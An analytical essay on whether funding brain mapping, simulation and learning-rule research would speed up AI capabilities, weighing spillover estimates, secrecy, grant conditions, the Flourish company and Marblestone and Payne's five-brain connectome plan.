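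The timeline, which cancelled out earlier, matters again in the breakthrough case. If advanced AI is three years away, no discovery can bring it five years closer, and a neuroscience project that starts now would have little time to discover anything. The 10 percent figure makes sense only for someone who expects advanced AI to take much longer. Byrnes is consistent on this point. He thinks cortical theory is dangerous because he expects language models to stall.

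Gundlach and colleagues also found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The transformer needed about one eighth as much computing power to reach an easy performance target, and about one twenty-ninth as much to reach a harder one. The factor of 352 appears only at the much larger computing budgets of 2023. This should worry a neuroscientist deciding whether a discovery is safe to publish, because a learning rule taken from the brain might likewise look mediocre in the small networks that a neuroscience laboratory can afford to train, but turn out to be valuable when an AI company tries it on thousands of chips. The reverse can also happen, and probably happens more often.

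### What changes when AI does the research?

AI systems now write much of the code used by AI researchers and run many of their experiments. The memo's 3 percent is based on a historical record that comes mostly from years when people did nearly all of this work.

As AI research is automated, a given discovery in neuroscience saves AI developers less time. If a finding about the cortex would save them a year of trial and error, it would save only three months once automated researchers make them four times as fast. Experiments on brains don't speed up nearly as much. Mice still take days or weeks to learn a task, and according to the memo, neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature. Neuroscience's share of AI progress should therefore shrink as the rest of AI research gets faster.

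However, automation makes brain data easier to use. Byrnes lists a candidate algorithm and many hours of skilled work among the things needed to understand a brain region, and AI systems can supply plenty of both. The MICrONS map and recordings are public, and a few research groups have only begun to examine them. An AI system could carry out a search that a laboratory of ten people would never attempt. It could write a thousand possible learning rules, simulate each one, discard those that produce the wrong pattern of synapse sizes, and test the rest on language.

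More labour doesn't help where the data can't settle the question. Ding and colleagues found that artificial networks trained by a standard method developed wiring much like the mouse's. An AI system that examined the same wiring would face the same ambiguity, and someone would have to run new experiments that intervene in living animals to resolve it.

Brain data may be most useful for choosing between ideas. Gershman suggests that when engineers propose an algorithm and neuroscientists then find it in the brain, that is a good clue that the engineers are on the right track. He thinks such clues are most useful when benchmarks don't separate the candidates well. Automated researchers will produce many more ideas than anyone can afford to test at full scale, and if Gundlach and colleagues are right, small tests can miss the best ones. If 100 candidate rules would each cost $1 million to test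 properly (both numbers are invented), recordings that ruled out 90 of them would save $90 million. But convolutional networks succeeded partly because their designers ignored what the cortex does, so a company that kept only the rules found in mice could throw away the best one.

AI companies have shown some interest in using neuroscience findings. Hassabis et al. (2017) wrote in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* that they would consider a newly found brain mechanism an excellent candidate for AI if it proved critical to a cognitive function. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which has the staff and chips to act on such a finding.

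Automation therefore makes scanning software and simulation engineering matter even less, because an AI company that needs a better image tracer or a faster simulator can have its own systems write one. Theoretical expertise becomes less scarce, although a correct theory of learning would be as easy to use as ever. Recordings of learning, and maps that compare trained and untrained animals, move up the ranking because computing can't replace an experiment that nobody has done. Once a funder publishes these data, it also can't take them back when a better AI system comes along to analyse them.

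The spillover from new data depends heavily on when the data arrive. A project that starts now might not deliver recordings or comparative maps on a useful scale until well into the 2030s. If AI keeps improving at its recent pace, developers will probably have little use for them by then. If progress stalls, developers will have automated researchers available and a good reason to use them to go through every public data set on how brains learn.

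## Can the low-spillover components advance without the others?

As a technical matter, the low-spillover components can mostly advance without the others. Researchers can slice, image and trace brain tissue without a theory of the cortex or an understanding of how synapses change during learning, as the MICrONS teams did. Engineers can likewise speed up a simulator with fixed synapses.

It is less clear that the components will stay separate. An organisation that wants a working emulation needs all four, so it can't stop at the low-spillover ones. Even if an organisation wants only maps and stops there, its maps may encourage other people to look for the theory.

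### Projects that stop partway

The critic who debated Byrnes in 2026 objects to emulation research because of what it would produce before it produced a faithful emulation of a human. He thinks such an emulation would be very valuable, because the emulated person could become more intelligent and then help protect humanity from other AI.

He uses "partial brain emulation" very broadly, to include systems that don't speak, think or learn. A simulation of one neuron counts if it stays accurate for a long time, and he often includes the tools and methods for building partial emulations. All of them capture some part of what makes human brains powerful.

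An emulation must reproduce many features of the brain, and some are much harder to study than others. The brainstem lies much deeper than the outer cortex, and changes in a neuron's shape or gene activity can take hours or days, while electrical signals take milliseconds. Researchers will therefore master some features years before others. In the meantime, they will be able to reproduce parts of human intelligence on a computer, but not a whole human. As in Bostrom's coupling argument, AI developers could combine those parts with their own methods.

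The critic thinks real projects will produce a long series of partial, noisy results. He admits that progress could in principle be all or nothing. For example, a team might spend 95 percent of its time building a scanner that produced no data, then switch it on and get everything at once. He thinks that solving anywhere from 5 to 95 percent of the problems would do harm, and that a project that makes much progress will most likely end up in that range. He sees a precedent in AI safety research, where researchers had to study what makes AI powerful to learn how to make powerful AI safe. He believes their published work sped up AI without solving the safety problem.

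Whether emulation research does harm overall depends on amounts as well as on the order of events. Let G be the benefit of a complete success and H the harm from a project that stalls, with probabilities q and r. The project is worthwhile if

q × G > r × H.

With a 5 percent chance of success and an 80 percent chance of stalling, the benefit of success has to be more than 16 times the harm of stalling. That is easy to believe if a stalled project brings advanced AI closer by a few days, but hard to believe if it does so by several years. The critic's argument requires this harm to be large, and he supports that only by reasoning about projects that nobody has yet attempted.

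One supporter of emulation told the critic that the spillover hardly matters, because AI companies are improving their models quickly anyway. The critic answered that this undermines the reason for wanting an emulation. Anyone who hopes an emulation will protect people from AI must believe it could do something important that AI can't. In that case, the project will put that ability on a computer for the first time, probably before it has emulated a complete human, and someone else could copy it.

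This is a good reply to people who want emulations for their ability, but a weaker one to people who want them for their motives. A government might want an emulated person to supervise a cleverer AI simply because the person could be trusted. Partial versions of that person might contain nothing an AI company lacked. The supervisor would still need enough ability to understand the AI, so the reply still partly applies.

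The same supporter suggested working up from flies to mice and then small primates, testing each emulation before starting the next. He was confident that an emulated mouse could never become a runaway superintelligence. The critic agreed that the mouse itself isn't the danger, but worried about what another group could build from it while the first team was working on monkeys. Testing on small brains first is a sensible way to check accuracy, but it also gives outsiders a series of working models to borrow from.

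### Copying without understanding, and working in secret

A project might try to avoid producing anything useful to AI developers by copying a brain without trying to understand it. With a scanner that recorded every atom and a computer large enough to model them all, the team could run the simulation. If it didn't work, they could close the project and publish nothing.

The scanner and computer needed for pure copying don't exist. One critic points out that proposals for making emulation practical usually save effort by moving away from pure copying. Modellers leave out molecular detail, fit unknown values by machine learning, or make one good model of a neuron and reuse it throughout the brain. To leave out detail safely, they have to learn which details matter, and a neuron model that works anywhere in the brain might also work outside it.

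The critic adds that a team able to copy a whole brain could have copied a small piece of cortex earlier. He is probably right, but the piece may not be very useful. An emulated person can work as a person even if nobody understands the emulation, but a piece of cortex without senses or a body does nothing useful until someone trains it, and that requires either the brain's learning rule or a substitute from machine learning. Pure copying would therefore have very little capabilities spillover, but it won't work, as Byrnes also argued with his comparison to Pong.

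Alternatively, a single well-funded organisation could do all the research in secret and release only a finished emulation. The critic thinks this secrecy would be very hard to sustain over the many years the work would take. Staff change jobs and take their methods with them, and a rumour that something works can be enough to make others try it.

A rough calculation supports him. If each employee has a probability λ of leaking something important in a given year, the chance of keeping the secret for N person-years is

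(1 − λ)^N.

A project with 500 people lasting 20 years has an N of 10,000 person-years. To have a 90 percent chance of no leak, it would need a λ, the chance that a given person leaks in a given year, of about one in 95,000. That is lower than most organisations could hope to achieve. But only the dangerous findings need to be secret. If only 20 theorists knew them, and they needed ten years, N would be 200, and even a λ of one in 1,000 would give an 82 percent chance of no leak. Secrecy is much more plausible for a small theory group than for a whole emulation project, and scanning and simulation with fixed synapses need little of it.

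The last way to avoid spillover is to leave out plasticity. The critic says this would also remove most of the emulation's usefulness, because the features that make an emulation useful also make its components useful for AI capabilities. This is a convincing objection to leaving plasticity out permanently, but not to leaving it out at first. Engineers could build and test a simulator with fixed synapses, and someone could decide years later whether to add learning.

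### Judging a project by what it reveals

Byrnes is enthusiastic about connectomics, but he accepts some of this argument. If someone announced an emulation project without giving details, he would guess, without much confidence, that it was harmful. He also agrees that an organisation trying to make a true human emulation is likely to create dangerous capabilities along the way.

The critic says his argument is mainly about complete emulation projects, not connectomics, because he can then argue that something in them must be dangerous without having to say which part. He is confident that a project that only made maps would not produce an emulation, but he doesn't know whether it would speed up AI. He finds it slightly plausible that connectomics does more good than harm.

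That leaves the question about separate components open, which is why Byrnes complains that the argument is too generic. He wants to know what a piece of work is, what it makes possible, and what people could learn from it, and doesn't much care whether it counts as a partial emulation.

The critic doubts that funders can make such judgements reliably. He compares them to buyers at a used-car lot, where there is probably a good car, but a buyer who can't tell which one it is should shop elsewhere. Researchers have often said they would speed up AI a little in exchange for a lot of safety. In the critic's view, the results have been bad and grantmakers failed to predict this. Byrnes replies that a bad record is a reason to be sceptical of the next proposal, but that someone still has to examine it. Otherwise, people could dismiss every warning of catastrophe because earlier ones were wrong.

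Some of Byrnes's own examples support the critic. He describes researchers who sincerely believe they are making AI safer while they work on new AI methods that he considers purely harmful. If specialists can misjudge their own work that badly, a funder who knows less could easily do the same.

Byrnes and the critic also disagree about the value of extra time. The critic said he wouldn't shorten a 30-year pause in AI development to 28 years for a 0.1 percentage-point better chance of solving alignment within ten years, though he admitted these numbers might be unfair to Byrnes. The critic thinks advanced AI is more likely than not to be over 20 years away, while Byrnes puts the chance of that somewhat below half.

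However, this matters less than the size of the spillover. Two years is about 730 days, whereas the illustrative figure for $100 million of scanning, based on the 2026 memo's estimate, was 0.16 days. At the critic's own exchange rate, the scanning would be worth funding if it improved the chance of solving alignment by about one in 4.6 million. He would reject the 0.16 days because he thinks a historical average is a poor guide to a project that gets close to a true emulation, but a mapping project on its own doesn't get close to one.

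### How cheap maps could attract theorists

A map can cause spillover even if AI developers learn nothing from it directly. According to Byrnes, understanding a brain region requires both data and ideas about what the data mean. This implies that maps and theories are complements, meaning that having more of one makes the other more valuable. For example, a theorist with a candidate learning rule can do more with a detailed map to test it against.

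Suppose that the rate of discovery is

Y = √(M × T),

where M is the amount of map data and T the amount of theoretical work. The benefit from a little more theory is then

∂Y/∂T = ½ × √(M / T).

If the productivity of each extra theorist grows with the square root of the number of maps, then making four times as many maps doubles it. The square root is only an illustration, but most formulas in which discovery needs both inputs also imply that more maps make theorists more productive.

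Even a small effect of this kind could matter. Under the earlier illustrative multipliers, learning theory causes 25 times as much spillover per dollar as scanning. If every $100 spent on scanning led someone else to spend an extra $4 on learning theory, the total spillover from the scanning would double.

Modellers began using the fruit fly map quickly. In May 2023, Philip Shiu and colleagues posted a simulation of the adult fly's whole brain, based on its wiring, eight weeks before the paper announcing the map appeared. But their simulation used very simple neurons and fixed synapses, and they applied it to circuits for feeding and grooming. The studies that used the MICrONS map were also mostly about cell types and connections. Maps clearly attract theoretical work, but there is much less evidence that they attract work on how brains learn.

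A funder can influence this by choosing what to map. Maps of the hypothalamus would mostly attract people interested in drives, which is what Byrnes wants. An emulation project can't be so selective because it needs the cortex too.

Lower costs could also change which experiments are worth doing. E11 Bio argues that a single mouse connectome would be useful, but that understanding brain disorders will require comparing many brains at different stages of development, health and disease. Those comparisons would require mouse maps to be routine and affordable, although a mouse brain is about 6,500 times larger than a fly's. Affordable maps would also let laboratories compare trained and untrained mice, so a large fall in price may matter more for spillover than any one map.

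The effect on AI capabilities also depends on what the extra theorists would otherwise have worked on. If a cheap map leads a talented researcher to leave an AI company and study the hypothalamus, AI development loses her work. Spillover increases if the map instead draws a neuroscientist from epilepsy research to cortical learning rules. Nobody has measured how common either kind of move is.

### Flourish

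Flourish, the company looking for the brain's core algorithm, plans to combine maps and theory in one laboratory. Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who used to work on wearable devices at Meta, and Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, founded it in 2025. SiliconANGLE reports that the laboratory will study cortical columns, small vertical units of the cortex, and that the company plans to equip it with electron microscopes. The company reportedly expects a breakthrough by about 2031.

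This makes Flourish an exception to the generalisation that AI companies don't image tissue, which was the main reason for rating the spillover from scanning machines very low. Cheaper microscopes and better tracing software would directly help at least this company. One exception doesn't justify a much higher rating, because the machines would speed up AI only if the maps led to useful ideas. But it does show that someone is willing to pay to find out whether the maps would lead to such ideas.

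The $500 million that Flourish raised in June 2026 could pay for a good deal of mapping. A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 84,000 neurons. Mapping them would cost about $8.4 million at $100 per neuron, the approximate cost of recent work on young zebrafish. Neurons in the mouse cortex are harder to trace, though. If each one needed 40 hours of proofreading at $25 an hour, the proofreading alone would cost $84 million. If Flourish spent all the money on mapping, it could therefore pay for roughly 6 to 60 such maps, enough for at least a small comparison of trained and untrained mice.

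Its stated aims go well beyond mapping. According to bb.lv's *Владелец 219-миллиардного состояния Безос создает искусственный мозг* (2026), a Russian-language news report, the company told investors that it was building the first synthetic intelligence with the computing ability, learning capacity and energy use of a human brain. Reardon wants it to run on 50 watts or less. By the company's estimate, reported by SiliconANGLE, a server graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a brain, or roughly 600 watts, so his target would be a twelfth of that. Flourish also wants to put a continuously learning model on consumer devices, and is working on a memory system that should reduce the training data a model needs.

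Flourish acknowledged in June that it had no results yet, bb.lv reports, though it hoped to present several models soon. If one of them works well, connectomics may not be the reason, because a model released in the next year or so could hardly depend on maps from a laboratory that was still planning to buy its microscopes in June. Better evidence that connectomics helped would be a learning rule that Flourish found in its own maps and then tested against the best existing methods.

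The size of the investment isn't strong evidence either. Jeff Bezos committed $50 million after a short video presentation from Williams, who used to work for him, and later doubled it. Bloomberg Law's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reports that Lux Capital is a major investor and that Reardon is a venture partner there. These investors may have good judgement, but they knew the founders and had no published results to assess. Their investment does show that private money will support a search for brain algorithms, which makes it more likely that somebody will use a new map to look for them.

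### Which requirement comes last?

The order in which the components mature also influences their effect on AI. Bostrom observes in chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* that how much warning people will have before emulations arrive depends on the order in which scanning, translation and simulation become good enough.

Let S, T and C be the years in which scanning, translation and computing become good enough for a human brain. The earliest possible year for an emulation is

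E = max(S, T, C).

Brain-inspired AI mainly needs the theoretical part of translation, so it could arrive soon after that theory is ready. It would then precede emulation by roughly the time between the theory and the last component emulation needs. If the theory is ready in 2035, computers in 2040 and a human scan in 2050, the lead is about 15 years. This assumes that AI developers still have something to gain from the theory. If they don't, the order in which the components are finished no longer matters for spillover, though it still affects how suddenly emulations arrive.

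Nobody knows which requirement will take longest. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, drew many random combinations of assumptions about computing, funding, scanning and neuroscience, and calculated when emulation would arrive under each. If emulation is feasible at all, the model gives it a significant chance of arriving before 2064. The technology that delayed it most varied between runs. When emulation arrived early, a fairly coarse model of the brain tended to be enough, while runs in which it arrived late were more likely to face shortages of computing power.

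If scanning came last, anyone could follow its progress, because researchers would scan a mouse brain and probably a monkey brain before a human one, and a human scan would need tens of thousands of microscopes. Few people would be surprised by when the first emulation arrived, but they might be surprised by how many there were. Storing one takes the memory of about 34,000 H100 chips, so a company with a million of these chips could run 29 copies as soon as the first one worked. Brain-inspired AI would almost certainly come earlier, since its developers would have had the theory for years and wouldn't need a complete brain scan.

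If computing comes last, emulation arrives most gradually. Scientists would already have a scanned brain and know how to model it, but the model would run too slowly or cost too much. The Fudan University simulation, for example, ran 120 times slower than real time. With the same number of chips and no better software, it would take about 28 years to reach real time if the links between chips keep improving at their recent rate. More chips would shorten that, but people would still see slow emulations before fast ones. Brain-inspired AI would again have a long lead, because its developers could redesign the algorithm to suit the computers they had. Unless emulation turns out to need much more molecular detail than most modellers expect, this order looks less likely than it did in 2008, because AI companies are paying for huge computer clusters.

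Emulation would arrive most suddenly if translation came last. Scans of human brains would already be in storage, and computers powerful enough to run emulations would be affordable. A small group could then supply the missing theory without any visible sign that it was close, since a learning rule can be a few lines long. Many emulations might follow quickly. But this is also the only one of the three orders in which emulation could arrive at about the same time as brain-inspired AI, because both would depend on the same discovery.

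Funding scanning and simulation but not theory makes this last order more likely. It therefore improves emulation's chances in the race but gives everyone less warning.

### Storing the maps before the theory exists

Byrnes used to doubt that emulation could come before other forms of human-level AI, but he became more hopeful when he imagined having complete human connectomes on a hard drive before anyone had the theory. He still expected brain-inspired AI to come first, but perhaps only narrowly. He thought that, with very good secrecy and some luck, the people who found the theory might use it only for emulation for a few years.

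He also listed reasons why emulation might need several more years after the theory arrived. Converting a person's memories would be difficult, and an adult's brain, which has spent decades learning to control a particular body, might adapt badly to a simulated one. People adapt to paralysis and to losing glands, so he thinks the mismatch between brain and body would probably cause delay more than failure.

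A more serious problem is that the stored maps might lack something essential. If memories depend partly on which genes are active inside each neuron, as some scientists believe, a map of the wiring wouldn't contain them. Byrnes thinks the full version of this theory is wrong but that a much weaker one might be true. Researchers who scan first have to decide what to measure before they know what an emulation needs. If they guess wrong, they will have to scan another brain with different labels, and scanning will be the last requirement to be met after all. Keeping some preserved brains unscanned would at least let them try again.

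It also matters which part of the theory comes first. If neuroscientists explained the cortex but not the steering circuits, an emulation would have the wrong innate drives. Byrnes suggests that researchers could run such an emulation for about a minute, before it became deranged, ask it what felt different or wrong, and use its answers to correct the drives. If neuroscientists understood the steering circuits first, Byrnes would be more comfortable with both kinds of AI, but he would still prefer emulation because nobody would have to train its values from scratch.

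The schedule is probably the biggest obstacle. In 2023, Byrnes thought it wasn't crazy to hope for a complete human connectome in the 2030s. A software engineer who had worked on the fruit fly map told him that even a mouse connectome within a decade would be optimistic. By 2026, Byrnes was suggesting a basic human map around 2040, or 2050 or later if money was short. His order of events requires the theory to remain undiscovered until then. If Flourish gets its breakthrough by 2031, brain-inspired AI could lead by nine years or more.

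If Flourish or another group discovered the brain's algorithms but hadn't yet turned them into a dangerous AI, an emulation project could reveal little more that would advance AI capabilities, so the critic thinks it might be worth racing to finish one. The project would be more likely to succeed if much of the scanning was already complete.

Cheaper scanning could also bring the theory forward, because maps and theory are complements. Suppose that without extra funding, the theory would arrive in 2045 and the human maps in 2050, so brain-inspired AI would lead emulation by about five years. If funding brings the maps forward to 2040 and, by helping theorists, the theory to 2043, the two technologies arrive almost together, but brain-inspired AI comes two years sooner. A funder has to decide whether the better chance of a tie is worth losing that time. The answer depends mainly on how much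 the maps help with theories of learning.

All these dates leave plenty of time for AI companies to reach advanced AI without using the brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* concludes that most of the value of investing in emulation now comes from a narrow and unlikely scenario in which governments impose a global moratorium on AI that lasts until emulation is ready.

During a moratorium, scanning brains and building simulators with fixed synapses would do little to help anyone break the ban. Work on learning rules could help a great deal, and a ban on large training runs wouldn't stop it. The critic points out that such conceptual research is hard to monitor because it needs few people and little computing power. The longer this research continued, the less computing power someone might eventually need to build the AI that the moratorium was meant to prevent.

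## What would funding only the low-spillover components involve?

A funder who paid for scanning but not learning theory would be practising differential technological development. Bostrom proposed this strategy in *Existential Risks* (2002) for technologies that nobody can realistically ban. He thought people could still influence the order in which such technologies arrive, by slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them. For example, vaccines should come before new biological weapons.

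Brain maps fit this idea less neatly than vaccines, which protect the people who receive them. A brain map protects nobody until someone uses it to build an emulation or to give an AI better motives. For the strategy to work, a funder has to predict which projects will spill over into AI, the benefits of the chosen projects have to outweigh any remaining spillover, and the money has to change what researchers do.

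A grant for low-spillover research can free a laboratory's own money for high-spillover research without anyone noticing. Suppose a laboratory has $2 million of its own and plans to spend half on mapping the hypothalamus and half on studying how the cortex learns. If a funder offers $1 million for the map, the laboratory may accept it and move its own mapping money to the cortex study. It will then produce the same map and spend twice as much on studying learning.

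### From scanning alone to steering circuits

An early version of the proposal appeared in an online discussion around 2020. One participant suggested that better neuron models would help people build brain-inspired AI, while better brain scanning would not. Emulation needs both, so it might make sense to work only on scanning.

Another participant asked what scientists would do with such expensive data during the decades it would take to get from insect-sized pieces of tissue to a human brain. This participant expected AI developers to train networks to imitate the data, much as they train language models on text. The first participant replied that evolution had probably fitted the brain's wiring to the way real neurons behave, so the wiring might be little use to artificial neurons that behave differently, but acknowledged that training a network on recorded brain activity could avoid this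 problem.

A scan of dead tissue contains no activity to imitate, so the admission is less damaging than it seems. But it does mean that a funder would have to define scanning narrowly enough to exclude recordings of neural activity. The MICrONS teams recorded their mouse's neurons before slicing its brain, and another project labeled connectomics could do the same.

In 2023, Byrnes argued that the maps were worth having for their own sake because they would help researchers understand the steering circuits. He had read probably hundreds of papers that used tracers, which show where a small group of neurons sends its axons, and said he would give up 20 functional brain-scanning papers for one tracer paper.

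Byrnes also supported Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that planned to map a brain and simulate it. He doubted that the simulation would work but hoped this wouldn't stop anyone from funding the mapping. In his view, reviewers can check plans for microscopes, tissue preparation and image processing one at a time, whereas experts don't agree on what a simulation needs. If he is right, low-spillover work is also easier to review. But a general donation to a company like Eon pays for both kinds of work, so a donor who wanted to fund only the mapping would have to restrict the grant to it.

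### Marblestone and Payne's plan

Marblestone and Payne propose a budget and a timetable for this idea in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, published the essay in a collection of projects meant to prepare the world for advanced AI. Both writers have a stake in the plan because it would use the methods of E11 Bio, which Payne runs. E11 Bio is a project of Convergent Research, which Marblestone co-founded.

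They ask Congress to give the National Science Foundation an extra $30 million a year for five years, $150 million in all. The money would pay for a non-profit organisation that would map five brains and then close. Two of the brains would come from a male and a female laboratory mouse. The others would come from a prairie vole, which forms lasting pairs; a tree shrew, which is territorial; and a naked mole-rat, which lives in highly cooperative colonies. Researchers could compare the brains to see which circuits all these animals share and which vary with their social behaviour.

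Technicians would cut each brain into thick slabs, enlarge the tissue, label the neurons with molecular barcodes and image them with fast light microscopes. Software would trace the neurons, and technicians would check the results with an electron microscope. The organisation would release images of about ten cubic millimetres of tissue in the first year and a complete male mouse connectome by the end of the second. The three other species would follow in the fourth year.

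About $50 million would go to equipment and $100 million to running costs. Marblestone and Payne think a mouse connectome could soon cost closer to $30 million than $1 billion. At $30 million, mapping the mouse brain's 70 million neurons would cost about 43 cents per neuron, less than a two-hundredth of the per-neuron cost of recent work on young zebrafish.

This price depends on several improvements all being made. Even if PATHFINDER's reported 84-fold saving applied to the Wellcome Trust's entire estimate, proofreading would still cost $83 million to $250 million per brain, so the barcodes would have to make most proofreading unnecessary. The microscopes would also have to be faster. At the speed of existing expansion microscopy, imaging a mouse brain in a year would take about 370 microscopes. At $200,000 each, the lowest price that *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*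 gives for a suitable one, they would cost $74 million, more than the plan's entire equipment budget. The same memo assumes that optics could become much faster. At the speed it assumes, about seven microscopes would be enough, which would fit the budget easily.

The plan's main claim about AI safety is that a map of the brain's reward circuits could serve as a reference design for an AI's motives. According to the IFP essay, reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model's outward behaviour but seems to leave its internal drives untouched. Marblestone and Payne compare the result to a sociopath who acts cooperatively without caring about anyone. Mammals have several, sometimes competing, reward circuits deep in the brain that push them towards bonding, parenting and play.

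Such a map would still need a theory to explain it, and the choice of animals also limits the benefit. A prairie vole's attachment to its mate is very different from human concern for strangers. The maps might usefully show how a brain attaches reward to other individuals in general, but they could not show which attachments make people decent.

Marblestone and Payne also count some forms of spillover as benefits. They say the maps could provide a wiring template for energy-efficient brain-inspired chips, and that graduate students would learn "brain-inspired AI engineering". In the fifth year, the organisation would hold a workshop with agencies including IARPA and DARPA, the US military's research agency, partly to plan uses in brain-inspired hardware. Making the maps requires neither the training nor the workshop, so a funder worried about spillover could pay to map the same five brains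 and drop both.

### Could a funder leave out the cortex?

A whole-brain map includes the cortex, the part that worries people most. The extra risk in this plan looks small because single maps may reveal little about learning, and the comparisons would be between sexes and species, not between trained and untrained animals.

A more cautious funder could map only the steering regions. A mouse's hypothalamus is roughly 10 to 15 cubic millimetres, about the size of the pilot volume that Marblestone and Payne promise in their first year, so a funder could ask them to take the pilot from there. At their target price of $30 million for a 500-cubic-millimetre brain, tracing the hypothalamus would cost less than $1 million, though the equipment would cost much more.

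Mapping only the steering regions would lose important information. Many axons that end in the hypothalamus start elsewhere, and a partial map would not show which cells they came from. In Byrnes's flinch example, a map of the hypothalamus alone would miss the part of the amygdala that links learned concepts to the innate reaction. Technicians could instead image the whole brain and trace only the neurons that connect to the steering regions. But anyone with a copy of the images could trace the rest later, so the funder would also have to restrict access to the images of the cortex.

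Leaving out the cortex also doesn't prevent laboratories from using the same machines to map it later. A laboratory that can map a vole's hypothalamus for $1 million can map fifty patches of mouse cortex the following year. Marblestone and Payne plan to open their facility in the fifth year to outside users who cover their own costs, and one of those users might want to compare trained and untrained mice.

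### Who pays for this work

The US government has taken up part of the idea. *Neuroscientists weigh in on White House proposal for ‘moonshot infrastructure’ for connectomics*, in The Transmitter, describes a July 2026 report that recommends a large programme in which industry and universities would work together to map mammalian brains. The stated medical aim is to find the circuits involved in depression, addiction and autism. In the discussion of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Byrnes says that he played some role in creating Marblestone and Payne's essay and that a White House document on funding priorities cited it.

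The White House's recommendation is not yet a budget, and some neuroscientists dislike it. Jason Shepherd of the University of Utah told The Transmitter that he supports large programmes but fears this one would squeeze out curiosity-driven research, which has already lost federal money. Thomas Insel, who used to run the National Institute of Mental Health, asked why the country should choose between industry and universities.

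If Shepherd is right about the squeeze, the programme might reduce spillover, because some of the money would come from laboratories that study how the cortex learns. That would be a poor reason to cut memory research that patients may one day need, though a funder who cared only about AI risk might welcome the reduction in spillover. Marblestone and Payne ask for new money partly because Congress gave multi-year funding to the health agency's share of an earlier brain programme and nothing to the National Science Foundation's share.

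That earlier programme, the BRAIN Initiative, began in 2013 and is still a major funder. It published a new road map in November 2025 (NIH BRAIN Initiative, 2025). According to The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers dream big amid shifts in leadership, funding*, one of its four priorities for the next decade is to advance NeuroAI, the exchange of ideas between neuroscience and AI. Transfer to AI is therefore one of the programme's goals, as it was for MICrONS. Two private funders, Flourish and Astera, also fund brain research in order to build AI. A funder who wanted to avoid this transfer would need a written rule for judging spillover, and could not take one from these programmes.

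### Two sample grants

Suppose a funder has $10 million and two applications. One team wants to map a mouse's hypothalamus, labeling neuropeptides and their receptors. The other wants to track cortical synapses for several weeks while mice learn, intervene to find what causes each change, and fit a plasticity rule to the results.

The table applies the three tests for spillover to both. Its last two rows use the earlier illustrative multipliers of one fifth for mapping and five for learning theory. The breakthrough row also uses the memo's 20 percent chance per decade that neuroscience supplies a missing idea.

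| | Labelled hypothalamus map | Cortical plasticity study |
|---|---|---|
| New information | A lot about drives, little about learning | Possibly a rule the brain uses to learn |
| Directness | Low: someone must work out what each cell group does | High: a programmer could soon test the rule |
| Would developers have it anyway? | Probably not, except for circuits that interest drug companies | Partly: other laboratories and companies are looking |
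| Average speed-up of AI | about 23 minutes | about 10 hours |
| Chance of supplying the breakthrough | about 1 in 35,000 | about 1 in 1,400 |

The map is the easy choice for limiting spillover, but the choice is harder for a funder who also wants to advance emulation, because the plasticity study addresses what emulation researchers most lack. Someone who funds only the map has to value it for alignment or medicine, or hope that others will supply the theory later.

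The funder could also attach conditions, and the most useful one for the map would limit which regions it covers. Byrnes lists a few places where steering circuits connect directly to the brain's learning algorithms, including the inferior olive, where the cerebellum's climbing fibres begin, and groups of dopamine neurons in the midbrain. They are outside the hypothalamus, but a grant for "the hypothalamus and brainstem" would include them. Excluding them would keep the project from studying how reward changes what an animal has learned, but the map would then show circuits that calculate rewards without showing where some of their signals go.

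A similar limit would undermine the plasticity study. The funder could pay for the measurements and forbid the team to fit a rule, but once the data were public, someone else could fit one, perhaps with automated help. To prevent that, the funder would have to keep the data private, and then other scientists couldn't check the findings.

The funder might let the team finish its work but ask it to delay publication. If other laboratories would have found the same rule three years later, a two-year delay would remove two thirds of the speed-up. The delay would also be hard on junior researchers, who need publications to get their next job. Other groups might spend those two years repeating the experiment or building on a mistake that the paper would have corrected.

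Delaying publication matters much more for a learning rule than for a mapping technique. The White House's *Science* (2026) describes the sociologist Harry Collins's research on laboratories that tried to copy a new laser in the 1970s. None succeeded from published sources alone, and everyone who built a working laser had spent time with someone who had already made one. Preparing brain tissue probably takes similar hands-on skill, so a paper about it gives a competitor only part of what they need, while a paper that states a learning rule may give them nearly everything.

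Barring AI developers from using the hypothalamus map would reduce the spillover but also remove the benefit, because the map can't improve an AI's motives unless they use it. This is why Marblestone and Payne want a viewer that "any AI lab can query". For a whole-brain project, a better compromise would be to publish the steering circuits and let approved medical researchers apply for access to the cortex data. This would slow research on autism and schizophrenia, both of which Marblestone and Payne link to differences in long-range wiring. The restriction would also be hard to enforce once anyone outside the project had a copy.

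A private foundation could impose such terms more easily than a government. The White House presents the Human Genome Project as a model for national research, including its rule that laboratories release their data to the public immediately.

### When funders misjudge a project

The critic who debated Byrnes distrusts funders' judgement because of their record. In *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, he adds that funders should give this record heavy weight in a decision even after examining a proposal's details. Byrnes complains that people looking for AI methods more powerful than language models describe their work with words such as "controllability", "robustness" and "interpretability", which makes proposals hard to judge.

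Even a fairly good reviewer would let through a lot of spillover. Imagine 100 applications that all claim to be low in spillover, but only 70 are. If reviewers judge each one correctly 80 percent of the time, they will approve 56 good applications and 6 bad ones. If each bad project causes 25 times as much spillover as a good one, the ratio between the two sample grants, those six will cause 73 percent of the spillover from approved projects. Reviewing still helps, because the average approved project causes less than half as much spillover as the average applicant would, but the critic would compare funding the approved projects with funding nothing.

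Funders could make fewer mistakes by relying on facts that a reviewer can check instead of applicants' opinions of their own work. Applicants have to state which tissue they will map, whether the animals will be trained, whether anyone will record the animals' neurons, and whether the budget pays for people to model learning. A rule based on those four facts would reject some harmless projects. It would also fail to exclude the circuits behind drives that guide learning, such as curiosity, because those circuits are in the tissue the rule allows.

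### The memo's estimate of cost-effectiveness

Emulation funding could be a poor use of money even if it had no capabilities spillover. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a $100 million investment would reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) by 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so the $100 million would reduce the risk by 0.03 basis points, or about three chances in a million.

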